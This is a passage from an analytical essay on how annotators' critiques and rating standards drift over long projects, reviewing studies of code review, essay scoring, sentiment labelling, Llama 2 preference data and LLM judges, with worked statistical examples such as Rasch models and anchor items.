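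In *How Does Code Reviewing Feedback Evolve?*, Wen, Lamothe and McIntosh (2022) sorted code review comments from the technology company Dell EMC into ten topics, using software that groups words that tend to occur together. They then compared reviewers by how many comments each had already written, and repeated the analysis on Nova, an open-source project. They conclude that experienced reviewers gave more technical feedback that depended on knowing the particular project.

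Their detailed results support this only in part. In both projects, experienced reviewers wrote fewer comments about procedure, such as a wrongly formatted description of a change, but also fewer about software design, which is a technical topic. Comments about code style, such as spacing, became more common with experience at Dell EMC and less common at Nova. A Dell EMC manager explained that senior staff had recently raised concerns about style, so the increase there may reflect what the team was asking for at the time, much as new guidelines would change annotators' critiques.

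Workload is another possible cause. More experienced reviewers also had longer queues, and when Wen and colleagues compared reviewers by workload instead, they got almost the same results. A busy expert may skip design problems because these problems take longer to explain.

Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, found less benefit from experience. They classified 2,500 comments from Nova by hand and gave each a usefulness score based on programmers' ratings of that kind of comment. People who had contributed more code wrote more useful comments, but those who had joined earlier wrote slightly less useful ones. Turzo and Bosu attribute this to casual contributors who had joined years before but written little code. Calendar time is a poor measure of experience for such people, as it would be for an annotator who logs in once a month.

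Reviewers also wrote less useful comments when they had often reviewed, or been reviewed by, the same person. Turzo and Bosu suggest that frequent partners overlook each other's strong areas and bring no fresh view. But a tenfold increase in shared reviews went with a score only 0.04 points lower, against a baseline of about 3. The whole statistical model also fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.026, where 1 is a perfect fit. Still, annotators who judge the same model for months may also stop looking closely where they expect it to do well.

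*Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025) describes the evidence linking programmers' experience to useful comments as conflicting. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) studies a telescope where applicants for observing time review one another's proposals. It reports that students' reviews were rated about as highly as senior researchers', and that ratings differed little with reviewers' own estimates of their expertise. The study compares different people, each at one stage of their career, so it can't show how any of them changed, but it suggests that expertise alone doesn't guarantee better feedback.

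### Why the results point in different directions

The choice of measure may account for much of the disagreement, because a real decline in specificity can show up in some studies and not in others. Suppose Marta, the annotator from the earlier examples, writes in September, "The third paragraph gives ethanol's boiling point as 87 °C, but it is 78 °C." By February, she writes, "There is a wrong figure in the third paragraph." Both comments are true, so her accuracy hasn't changed. The writer could find and correct the mistake from either, so a measure based on later changes might not change either. A journal editor would probably score the February comment lower. Distinct-2 would fall only if Marta kept reusing that sentence.

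The writers also worked under different conditions:

| Writers | What they learn about the result | Who checks the work | If they lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption writers | Accepted or rejected | Other workers, for truth | They can quit at once |
| Journal reviewers | The editor's decision and the other reviews | Editors, with little feedback | They can decline, or write less |
| Microsoft reviewers | How the code changed | The code's author, in replies | Reviewing is still part of the job |
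| AI annotators | Usually little | Vendors and automatic checks | They can quit, or write less |

Seeing the result of their feedback should help reviewers, because a programmer whose comment is too vague soon gets a question back, but it isn't enough by itself. The reviewers at Callaham's journal received the editor's decision and the other reviews of the same manuscript, yet their scores still fell. They could see what happened to the paper, but not which parts of their own review had been useful. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) reports a trial at the journal in which newcomers' scores also fell, with or without a mentor.

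Familiarity with the material is a stronger explanation for the Microsoft results. A programmer who returns to a file already knows its design and can focus on the new code. Annotators get a new request each time, so they have less prior knowledge to use. They can still learn the guidelines and one model's typical mistakes, which might improve their critiques for a few weeks. But Turzo and Bosu found no significant benefit at Nova from knowing the file, so even this explanation doesn't hold everywhere.

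Checking may explain why the captions stayed true but became more repetitive. Workers had to write true descriptions and make those of the same image differ from one another, but nothing stopped them from reusing phrases on the next image. The same pattern could appear in AI projects that mainly check the form of a critique.

Being able to leave affects both who stays and how hard they try. A bored caption writer could move to another task that afternoon. For an unpaid reviewer who feels obliged to accept an invitation, writing three sentences instead of two pages is easier than declining. Well-paid annotators with few similar jobs available might also stay after losing interest, in which case low turnover would be a poor sign that the work was still good.

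AI annotators probably have most in common with the caption writers, since both do a lot of paid work on changing material and rarely see how anyone uses what they write. Over a long tenure, their feedback will therefore most likely keep passing the checks but become more repetitive. This is a guess, because a caption takes seconds to write and requires much less judgment than a critique.

### A recent annotation project

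In a small ten-week project, three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, but wrote no critiques (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*). Between the first and last main batches, agreement among the students fell from a κ of 0.92 to 0.60. They also worked faster and gave longer runs of identical labels, with the average length rising from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

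The runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If someone uses three labels in shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the tweets come in random order, the average run length is:

$$\frac{1}{1-(p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2)}$$

In the final dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so a careful annotator's runs of the same label would be expected to average 1.6 tweets. An annotator who never used "positive" and used the other two labels equally often would average 2. Runs could therefore lengthen because the mix of tweets changed, or because the students drew the line between labels differently, even if they were just as attentive.

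An even simpler explanation for the fall in agreement is that the students may have stopped conferring. κ was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The tool hid their choices from one another, but students working at the same moment may have been in the same room and talking. The average gap between the first and last label on a tweet grew from under a day in the first two batches to over 20 days by the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the growing gaps to tests and deadlines. If the students did confer at first, the early agreement was artificially high, and agreement fell partly because they began to work alone.

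## Drift in the standards annotators apply

The Setswana students agreed less and less over ten weeks, but that doesn't show whose standard changed, or whether any did. Drift in a standard is a lasting change, as when Marta starts grading responses with one wrong date "slightly helpful" instead of "mostly helpful". Her critiques may be as specific about the date as before, but a model trained on her grades will learn that a wrong date matters more.

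If Marta is only tired, her old standard should return after a rest. If she is inconsistent, she will grade a repeated response higher on some days and lower on others, and over many responses the differences will roughly cancel out, whereas drift mostly goes in one direction.

A justified change of mind can look like drift in the data. An annotator may learn that some common medical advice is out of date and start marking it down, which makes her later grades more accurate. Only her reasons or an expert's check would show that she was right to change. Even then, her later grades penalise advice that her earlier grades rewarded, so someone should regrade the earlier responses.

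### Three ways a standard can move

Here is how Marta might grade five responses from 0 to 4 in September, and again in February after three different kinds of drift:

| Response | September | Stricter throughout | Retreat to the middle | Moved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Several wrong facts | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but incomplete | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Complete, with one invented source | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
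| No faults | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The first kind of drift would show up in a chart of Marta's average grade, but the second would not. In the third, she has started treating invented sources as a serious fault instead of a minor one, so the effect on her average depends on how many responses contain an invented source.

Asking an annotator to compare responses instead of grading them protects only against drift that raises or lowers all her grades equally. If she has started judging everything as middling, she can no longer separate an incomplete response from one with several wrong facts. If she has changed what a criterion covers, she now prefers the incomplete response to one with an invented source, when she used to choose the one with the invented source.

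### High agreement can hide drift

Projects usually check their annotators by measuring how well they agree, but people whose standards move together will continue to agree. Suppose two annotators each judge 100 responses good or bad in September and another 100 of the same quality in February:

| | September | February, both stricter | February, one stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 45 | 25 | 27 |
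| Both say bad | 45 | 65 | 47 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

When two annotators both grow stricter, each calling, say, 30 responses good instead of 50, κ (their agreement corrected for chance) hardly changes. When only one grows stricter, κ falls sharply but doesn't show which annotator changed. Raw agreement can even rise as standards get worse, because two annotators who give nearly everything a 2 will usually match.

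High agreement doesn't prove that a rating scale works. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments to measure how hateful the comments were. On the question about violence, agreement was 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But a stronger answer option did not always require a more hateful comment, so the options were out of order.

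### When faults become rare

One cause of drift is a change in how often annotators see a fault. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots shown to one group always came from the blue end of the range, while for the other group that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier said were not, while the first group's judgments had barely changed.

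In further experiments, the shift still occurred when participants knew that blue dots would become rarer, when researchers asked them to be consistent, and when researchers also offered $10 to the five most consistent. Going by the study's regression coefficients, the prize reduced the effect by about 30%, while the request alone didn't reduce it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants' idea of blue narrowed.

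In another experiment, closer to annotation, participants read 240 research proposals and decided whether each was ethical enough to go ahead. After unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. An annotator judging an improving chat model could begin to treat a clumsy sentence as a serious fault once invented facts had become rare. The project would then record less improvement than there had been.

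Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most earlier research, much of it on visual search, this led people to miss more targets when targets were rare. Feedback seems to affect which way people shift. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who learned after each image whether they were right became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, people shifted slightly the other way, but the shift was not statistically significant.

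The second result is more relevant to AI annotators, who usually learn little about whether their judgments were right. It suggests that they would become slightly stricter. If a vendor began telling them whether each judgment was right, they could become more lenient instead. The skin-lesion study also found that when people had feedback, the standard they formed in one block of images carried over into the next. An annotator who moves from a weak model's responses to a strong model's may likewise keep applying the old standard.

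### Criteria that form during judging

Annotators may also change their standard because it was incomplete to begin with. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners use a tool for checking a language model's output. Most worked on the task provided, in which the model picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, graded outputs good or bad, and looked at how well automatic checks matched their grades. Sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes.

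Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of fault, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One participant said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

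Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, but some of it is a justified change of mind. Someone who has seen 50 outputs knows more about what can go wrong than someone who has seen none. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is harder to defend, because a mistake doesn't become acceptable by being frequent. One participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistency checks could encourage the same behaviour, and the project would then record a steady standard that the annotator no longer believed in.

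These participants were inventing their own criteria. Annotators usually get written guidelines, but these still leave gaps. HelpSteer3's annotators, for example, had to separate "slightly" from "partially" helpful responses, and most people would need to see a range of responses before they could do that consistently. Such changes in standards should be most common in an annotator's first days and then fade, unless a new model makes new kinds of mistakes. The study didn't measure how many grades would change, and it was too small to estimate this.

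### Drift among trained essay scorers

Exam boards have studied drift for decades because a student's grade shouldn't depend on which week someone marked the paper. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters on a Californian exam in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted towards the mean. If that means harsh and lenient raters became more alike, they would have agreed more even if their shared standard was wrong.

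Over longer periods, the effect on students seems small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research published in 2019, in which essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved students' final scores by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. The company scores exams commercially, so it has an interest in this result, but the research appeared in an academic journal.

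The same drift could affect an annotation project more than an exam. A final exam score combines many questions, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, but a reward model trained on separate ratings for correctness and verbosity would learn both shifts. Exam raters also tend to have more training and stay longer than annotators. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, argue that AI projects often rely on smaller groups of temporary workers, so a few unusual raters can distort the data.

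### What happened to the Setswana labels

In Abdulmumin and colleagues' study, annotator agreement (κ) fell from 0.92 to 0.60, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth of the seven batches. They recorded when each student labelled each tweet, which helps to compare fatigue, scheduling and conferring as explanations for the fall.

Two of the three students also began giving more long runs of identical labels in the fifth batch, which suggests they were paying less attention. But their speed doesn't support this explanation. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when κ was steady, and they took about as long over tweets they disagreed on as over the others. Tiredness should have worn off between sittings, so lost interest would explain a ten-week decline better than fatigue.

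Scheduling fits the dates. The fifth batch ran from 10 to 18 April, around the end of a university quarter, and the seventh stretched from 24 April to 24 May. As the students' timetables diverged, so did the times at which they labelled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
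| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

If every tweet in the final batch had a gap of more than a day, these figures alone would predict a κ of 0.65, close to the actual 0.60. But the long gaps come mostly from late batches, so κ may be low for long gaps because the students had lost interest by then. Comparing short and long gaps within one batch would help separate the effect of the gap from that of lost interest.

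A long gap could also by itself make annotators less accurate. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) studied people who score essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found that in live scoring, they were less accurate after more days away. Time off helps tired annotators recover, but they may also forget where the boundaries between ratings were.

The top two rows of the table suggest that the students conferred. κ drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute, then stays the same for gaps of up to a day. Standards are unlikely to move that much within an hour and then stop. The students were labelling a tweet every 10 or 20 seconds, so if one had been a second slower per tweet, they would have been a minute apart after 60 tweets. They stayed within a minute of one another on 901 tweets, so they probably sat down together and kept pace.

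Conferring therefore best explains the near-perfect agreement at the start. It doesn't explain why κ falls again, from 0.80 to 0.65, when the gap exceeds a day. Lost interest, forgetting and real drift could all contribute to this fall.

Any drift was probably at the boundary between negative and neutral. Pairs of students split between those two labels 1,448 times, compared with 420 times between positive and neutral. Abdulmumin and colleagues report in their results that confusion between negative and neutral grew in later batches, but in their discussion they say that it was stable and that confusion rose across all pairs of labels. The share of tweets that each student labelled neutral in each batch would help show whether one of them had moved the boundary.

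The students didn't use the software's comment box, so the data contains only labels and can't show whether written explanations would have become vaguer.

### Separating a stricter annotator from worse work

If Marta's ratings fall, either she has become stricter or the responses have got worse. Exam researchers separate the two with the many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply to AI ratings:

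$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that annotator j gives response n a rating of k instead of k − 1 on criterion i. θ is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to do well on the criterion, and ρ is the annotator's severity. τ is the threshold for each step up the scale, and this threshold can differ between annotators.

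This version gives each annotator one severity for the whole project. To allow for drift, add a time term:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijkt}}{P_{nij(k-1)t}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - (\rho_j + \gamma_j t) - \tau_{jk}$$

Here t is the number of months since the annotator started, and γ is how much stricter they become each month. If the change isn't steady, the model can give each period its own severity, as in Hoskens and Wilson's study. The other kinds of drift need different terms. A retreat to the middle would spread an annotator's thresholds apart over time, because a response would have to be much better to get the top rating or much worse to get the bottom one. A moved boundary could appear as a change in the annotator's severity on a single criterion.

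The time term alone can't distinguish a change in Marta's severity from a change in response quality, because the formula contains only the difference between the two. Raising every February response's quality by 1 and Marta's severity by 1 would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Anchor items, the fixed responses that she judges again later, make it possible to tell the two changes apart.

Suppose for simplicity that Marta only chooses between "good" and "not good", and that δ and τ are zero. The log-odds of "good" are then θ − ρ:

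| | September | February | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items she calls good | 73% | 50% | −1 |
| New responses she calls good | 73% | 27% | −2 |

Marta's severity has risen by 1, since nothing else could have changed her judgments of the anchors. That accounts for half of the fall on new responses, so their quality has also fallen by 1. By her September standard, she would have called 50% of the February responses good.

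Without anchor responses, comparing annotators' ratings of the same responses could show that one annotator had become harsher than the others. But if all of them had become harsher by the same amount, the usual practice of setting average severity to zero would make the whole change look as if the responses had got worse.

This method needs a fair number of anchors. With 20 judgments in each month, the estimated rise of 1 in Marta's severity would have a margin of error of about 1.3, so her severity might not have changed at all. With 100, the margin would be about 0.6. These figures assume the two months' judgments are independent. A scale with more grades would usually need fewer judgments. Marta also mustn't recognise the anchors, or she may repeat her old answers and hide the drift.

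The American testing organisation ETS uses a related check for exams that reuse a question (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*). The later raters rescore a sample of the original answers, and analysts compare the new scores with the original ones by exact agreement or by their averages (*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, 2022). Both drift and random inconsistency lower exact agreement, so only the averages show whether scoring has become stricter.

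Reusing a response as an anchor could be even more useful for written critiques. If Marta critiqued the same response in September and February but gave the location of a wrong figure only in September, easier material in February couldn't explain the difference.

### Correcting OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the model without the time term on 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on summarising news. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models, human writers and the first three sentences of each article. Agreement was modest, with a weighted κ between 0.31 and 0.50 depending on the criterion.

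Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, who also kept to the middle of the scale, had scored summaries from a model trained on human feedback. In the raw averages, that model ranked below two models trained without human feedback. After the correction, it and another model trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

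The new ranking is less certain than this suggests. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the statistical model separately for each source of summaries, and couldn't get estimates from a version that included source as a term. If each fit set its own raters' average severity to zero, a source whose raters were all harsh would still look worse than it was. Many summaries also had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The results show that correcting for severity can change which model looks best, but they don't establish which model was best.

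This correction wouldn't remove drift. It compares raters with one another but gives each a fixed severity for each source, so someone who was lenient in the first month and harsh in the last would look average.

### Hidden repeats

A check that takes less work is to show annotators some items they have already labelled, without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of how often language-processing papers use the phrase "rather than". Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase and labelled each one annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked in two batches, and 40 early items from each batch reappeared later in the same batch under new identifiers.

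The first annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and the second to 67 (84%). The first switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the second switched to it twice and never away. With only five switches to "annoying" and four away from it, the changes look like inconsistency. If the annotators had become easier to annoy, they would have switched to "annoying" much more often than away from it.

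Other results still suggested drift. The second annotator found 5.6% of uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The first annotator's rate for those papers didn't change, but all four of the 2019 uses they found annoying were in the second batch. The repeats couldn't be used to detect a change between batches because each was within a single batch. Even if they had spanned both, a rise of 4.4 percentage points would have changed only three or four labels out of 80.

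The result also fits poorly with Levari and colleagues' finding. The second batch had a larger share of recent papers, in which annoying uses were more common, so on that finding the annotators should have become harder to annoy. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may have made the first annotator more sensitive. If so, an annotator who reads one chat model's favourite phrases for months could mark them down more and more heavily, even though a new user might not mind them.

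### Model judges change between versions

Language models that judge in place of people don't get tired or bored, but their standards can change when the developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Because every model scored the same essays, differences between versions can't come from the work:

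| Version change | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its students' average would have fallen by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed.

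Correlation with human scores barely reflected such differences. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, although the most lenient model's average score was 219 points higher than the harshest model's. Correlation measures whether two judges put essays in a similar order, so taking 100 points off all of one judge's scores leaves it unchanged.

Sunkavalli had predicted that weighted κ would also stay the same when a model version changed, but it clearly moved in four of the five cases. The shifts showed up in κ because the human scores stayed fixed while the models changed. Two annotators who drift together have no such fixed reference, so the κ between them may not reveal the drift.

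Anchors also work for models. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of a model would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest would require about 100 essays. Adjusting each version against 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the false 133-point fall on average. But the models were still inaccurate. The typical error across the 12 models fell only from 191 points to 160, because each model also disagreed with the human scores on particular essays.

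Human drift can be gradual and differ from person to person, so it is harder to correct than a new model version, which changes every later judgment at once. If the old version is still available, a project can also run both on the same responses and measure the difference directly, but the provider may withdraw it, as happened with Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study. This comparison is never possible with a person, because an annotator like Marta can't go back to her September standard to judge February's responses.

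## How feedback changes over a project's lifetime

A project's critiques can become vaguer even if every annotator works exactly as before, without tiring or lowering their standards. Suppose annotators write a specific critique 90% of the time when a response has a clear fault, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. In the first month, 60% of responses have a clear fault, so 70% of critiques are specific. Six months later, the responses come from a better model and only 20% have a clear fault, so only 50% of critiques are specific.

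Let S be the share of all critiques that are specific. If w is the share of critiques that annotators write under condition k, and s is the share of those that are specific, the change in S splits into two parts:

$$\Delta S = \sum_k \bar{s}_k\,\Delta w_k + \sum_k \bar{w}_k\,\Delta s_k$$

A bar over a term means its average across the two periods. The left-hand sum covers changes in the mix of work, and the right-hand sum covers changes in how people write about the same kind of work. In the example, the change in the mix accounts for the whole 20-point fall. The conditions could also be vendors, guideline versions or rates of pay, if the project recorded them.

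### Llama 2's growing share of near-ties

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat model (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). Annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two responses from different versions of the model, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta reports that the share of "negligibly better/unsure" ratings grew dramatically over the 14 batches and that strong preferences became rarer.

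Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models. Later batches used responses from newer versions of Llama 2, and people find it hard to choose between two equally good responses.

This explanation works only if the two responses have also become more alike. In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the gap between their scores matters, so if both improve by the same amount, choosing between them is no harder. If the gap shrank from 2 points to 0.5, people would pick the better response 62% of the time instead of 88%. A narrowing gap is plausible because once both responses get the facts right, they may differ only in style.

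But the models weren't the only thing that changed (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per response | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 163 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 230 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 259 | 1,008 |

By the end of Meta's project, annotators had about 520 tokens of response to compare each time, up from about 320. Touvron and colleagues say examples got longer because Meta deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations. But the number of turns ended about where it began, so longer responses probably account for most of the growth. Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. An annotator who didn't have time to check two long answers to a hard question could honestly choose "unsure", even if one answer was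 much better. The label doesn't distinguish that annotator from one who read both answers and found them equally good.

### Better models, tired annotators or new ones?

Boredom among long-serving annotators is unlikely to explain much of the trend, because there can't have been many of them. The last batch was 45 times as large as the first, and the last four batches contained more than half of all the comparisons. Touvron and colleagues say that Meta added annotators over time and that annotators became more efficient with practice. Even if each person had become three times as productive, the workforce would have grown 15-fold, so at most one in 15 of the people who worked on the last batch could have worked on the first.

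Fatigue within a session could raise the weekly share only if sessions got longer, moved to a worse time of day or became more tiring. Longer responses might well have made them more tiring.

The arrival of new staff is a stronger rival explanation. Newcomers may be less confident, or may come from a vendor that trains people to give cautious ratings. Earlier, when annotators were writing example responses, Meta had found that models trained on different vendors' data performed very differently. Its entry tests should have reduced such differences. One required candidates to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. But people who pass the same test can still differ in how readily they say "unsure".

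Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Pairs from week 1, judged again in week 14 | Each annotator's share of "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| More similar responses | Clear preferences return | Rises when a new model arrives |
| Fatigue | Tired annotators are unsure about these too | Rises during a session and falls after a break |
| New staff | Newcomers are unsure about these too | Steady, but higher for newcomers |
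| Harder prompts | Clear preferences return | Higher on hard prompts, whatever the week |

Repeating a few hundred early pairs would therefore resolve much of the uncertainty, but it couldn't separate the effect of more similar responses from that of harder prompts. Meta could separate the two by comparing responses to prompts of equal difficulty.

Scoring the responses with reward models is an easier check. If the responses became more alike, the gap between their scores should have shrunk. If annotators only became less willing to commit themselves, the gap should have stayed the same while "unsure" ratings increased.

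Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they chose "negligibly better/unsure". Pairs of nearly equal responses would produce that result, but so would annotators who stopped reading and picked at random, so the published accuracy figures don't show whether annotators became careless.

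Meta's explanation probably accounts for most of the rise, since every annotator, new or old, was judging better models by the end. But Touvron and colleagues don't test it against the other explanations, and the rating data can't show how much of the rise came from changes in the annotators. The procedure also didn't include written critiques. If it had, they would probably have become vaguer too, because there is less to say about a difference one can barely see.

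### What Meta changed for Llama 3

For its next model, Llama 3, Meta changed the task in ways that should have made feedback more specific. After picking the better response, annotators could edit it, or tell the model what to improve and have it try again. An edit shows where the fault is and what would fix it. Meta also reviewed the data, gave annotators regular feedback on their work, and made prompts harder as the model improved.

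Such coaching makes trends harder to interpret. If annotators began to mention missing sources in the fourth round, they might have become more observant, or Meta might have told them to. Without a dated record of the advice, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

The lowest rating on the scale also changed, to "marginally better", so annotators who would have chosen "unsure" for Llama 2 had to state a slight preference. A chart combining the two projects would show uncertainty disappearing when the label changed, even if annotators were just as unsure as before.

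Meta then trained only on pairs where annotators called one response better or significantly better. This is sensible if weak preferences are mostly noise, but it would exclude a growing share of near-ties from the training data. The project would have to collect more comparisons to get the same number of usable ones.

### Old reward models and new batches

Meta gave more detail about a later project, a set of AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind them. Annotators compared pairs of responses and chose the more engaging one. After each new batch, Meta trained a reward model on all the data so far, then tested it on earlier and later batches. Here is how often each reward model agreed with annotators who judged ready-made conversations (50% is chance):

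| Latest batch in training | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 57.2% on a batch collected less than four weeks later. Two features of the table suggest that this drop did not happen because annotators had changed their minds about what makes a good response.

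It seems likely that annotators' standards were broadly stable and the material was new. The September model did about as well on December's batch as on October's, whereas it should have done worse on each later batch if standards had drifted steadily. The December model did well on every batch, which would have been difficult for a single model if later annotators had often contradicted earlier ones. It might have learned to recognise the style of each month's responses and apply a different standard to each, but this seems less likely. Nie and colleagues attribute the stability to their decision to keep the guidelines as consistent as possible.

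The test pairs may also have resembled the training pairs from the same batch, for example because they involved the same characters. That would exaggerate the difference between batches a model was trained on and those it wasn't.

Reward models were less accurate when annotators chatted with the character themselves and judged its replies as they went. The models scored 50% to 55% on later batches of this kind, and only 61% to 67% on the newest batch in their training data. Annotators wrote half of each conversation, so a change in what they liked to talk about would also have changed the material they judged.

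Low accuracy can also come from noisy labels. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. An untrained baseline model matched one randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time, and after training the rate was between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. Testing against single annotators had hidden nearly all of the improvement. A reward model that scores 52% on a later batch may therefore predict people's preferences better than its score suggests.

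Meta changed its questions for annotators as new features and new kinds of failure appeared. After one version of the model overused emojis, Meta adjusted the guidelines to discourage them. If those annotators had also been writing critiques, complaints about emojis would have become more common even if their personal taste had not changed. Meta kept two questions the same throughout: whether the response refused a reasonable request, and whether it used a stock phrase. Answers to fixed questions like these are much easier to compare over time.

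### Internal and external annotators at IBM

How a client communicates with its annotators can also change their work. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups at IBM from May 2024 to May 2025. Seven internal annotators could message the researchers directly and were paid by the hour. Forty others worked for an outside company, received feedback only through its representative, and were paid only for conversations that passed review.

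Both groups built test conversations for a chatbot that answers questions from documents. They wrote the questions, searched for relevant passages and corrected the chatbot's answers. IBM wanted questions the chatbot would get wrong, so corrections were a sign of quality. After a pilot, the researchers told both groups that their questions were too easy, gave them better examples, and added hints and a checklist to the software.

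| | External, pilot | External, main phase | Internal, pilot | Internal, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Share of answers corrected | 28% | 71% | 41% | 92% |
| Different relevant passages per turn | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

In one project, new instructions and tools seem to have had a large effect on both internal and external annotators. Some of the external group's improvement came from selection, since the outside company had already rejected 309 of the 800 conversations its annotators wrote for the main phase. The gap between the groups is also smaller than it appears from the totals. Internal annotators corrected more than twice as many answers per conversation, partly because their conversations were nearly twice as long.

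Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that closer contact produced better work. In the final review, 87% of the internal group's conversations passed, compared with 69% of the external group's. But the reviewers were the internal annotators, who may have preferred conversations like their own. The internal group was also more experienced, and could spend an hour on a conversation without losing money. External annotators, who reported taking 30 to 45 minutes, had a reason to stop as soon as the work was likely to pass. IBM would have needed to pay both groups the same way to isolate the effect of contact.

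The study also compares phases rather than following each person through the year, so it can't show whether anyone's work declined. It does suggest that practice alone isn't enough to prevent mistakes, since three of ten external annotators who had each written more than 100 conversations still described the steps in the wrong order.

### Have conference reviews got worse?

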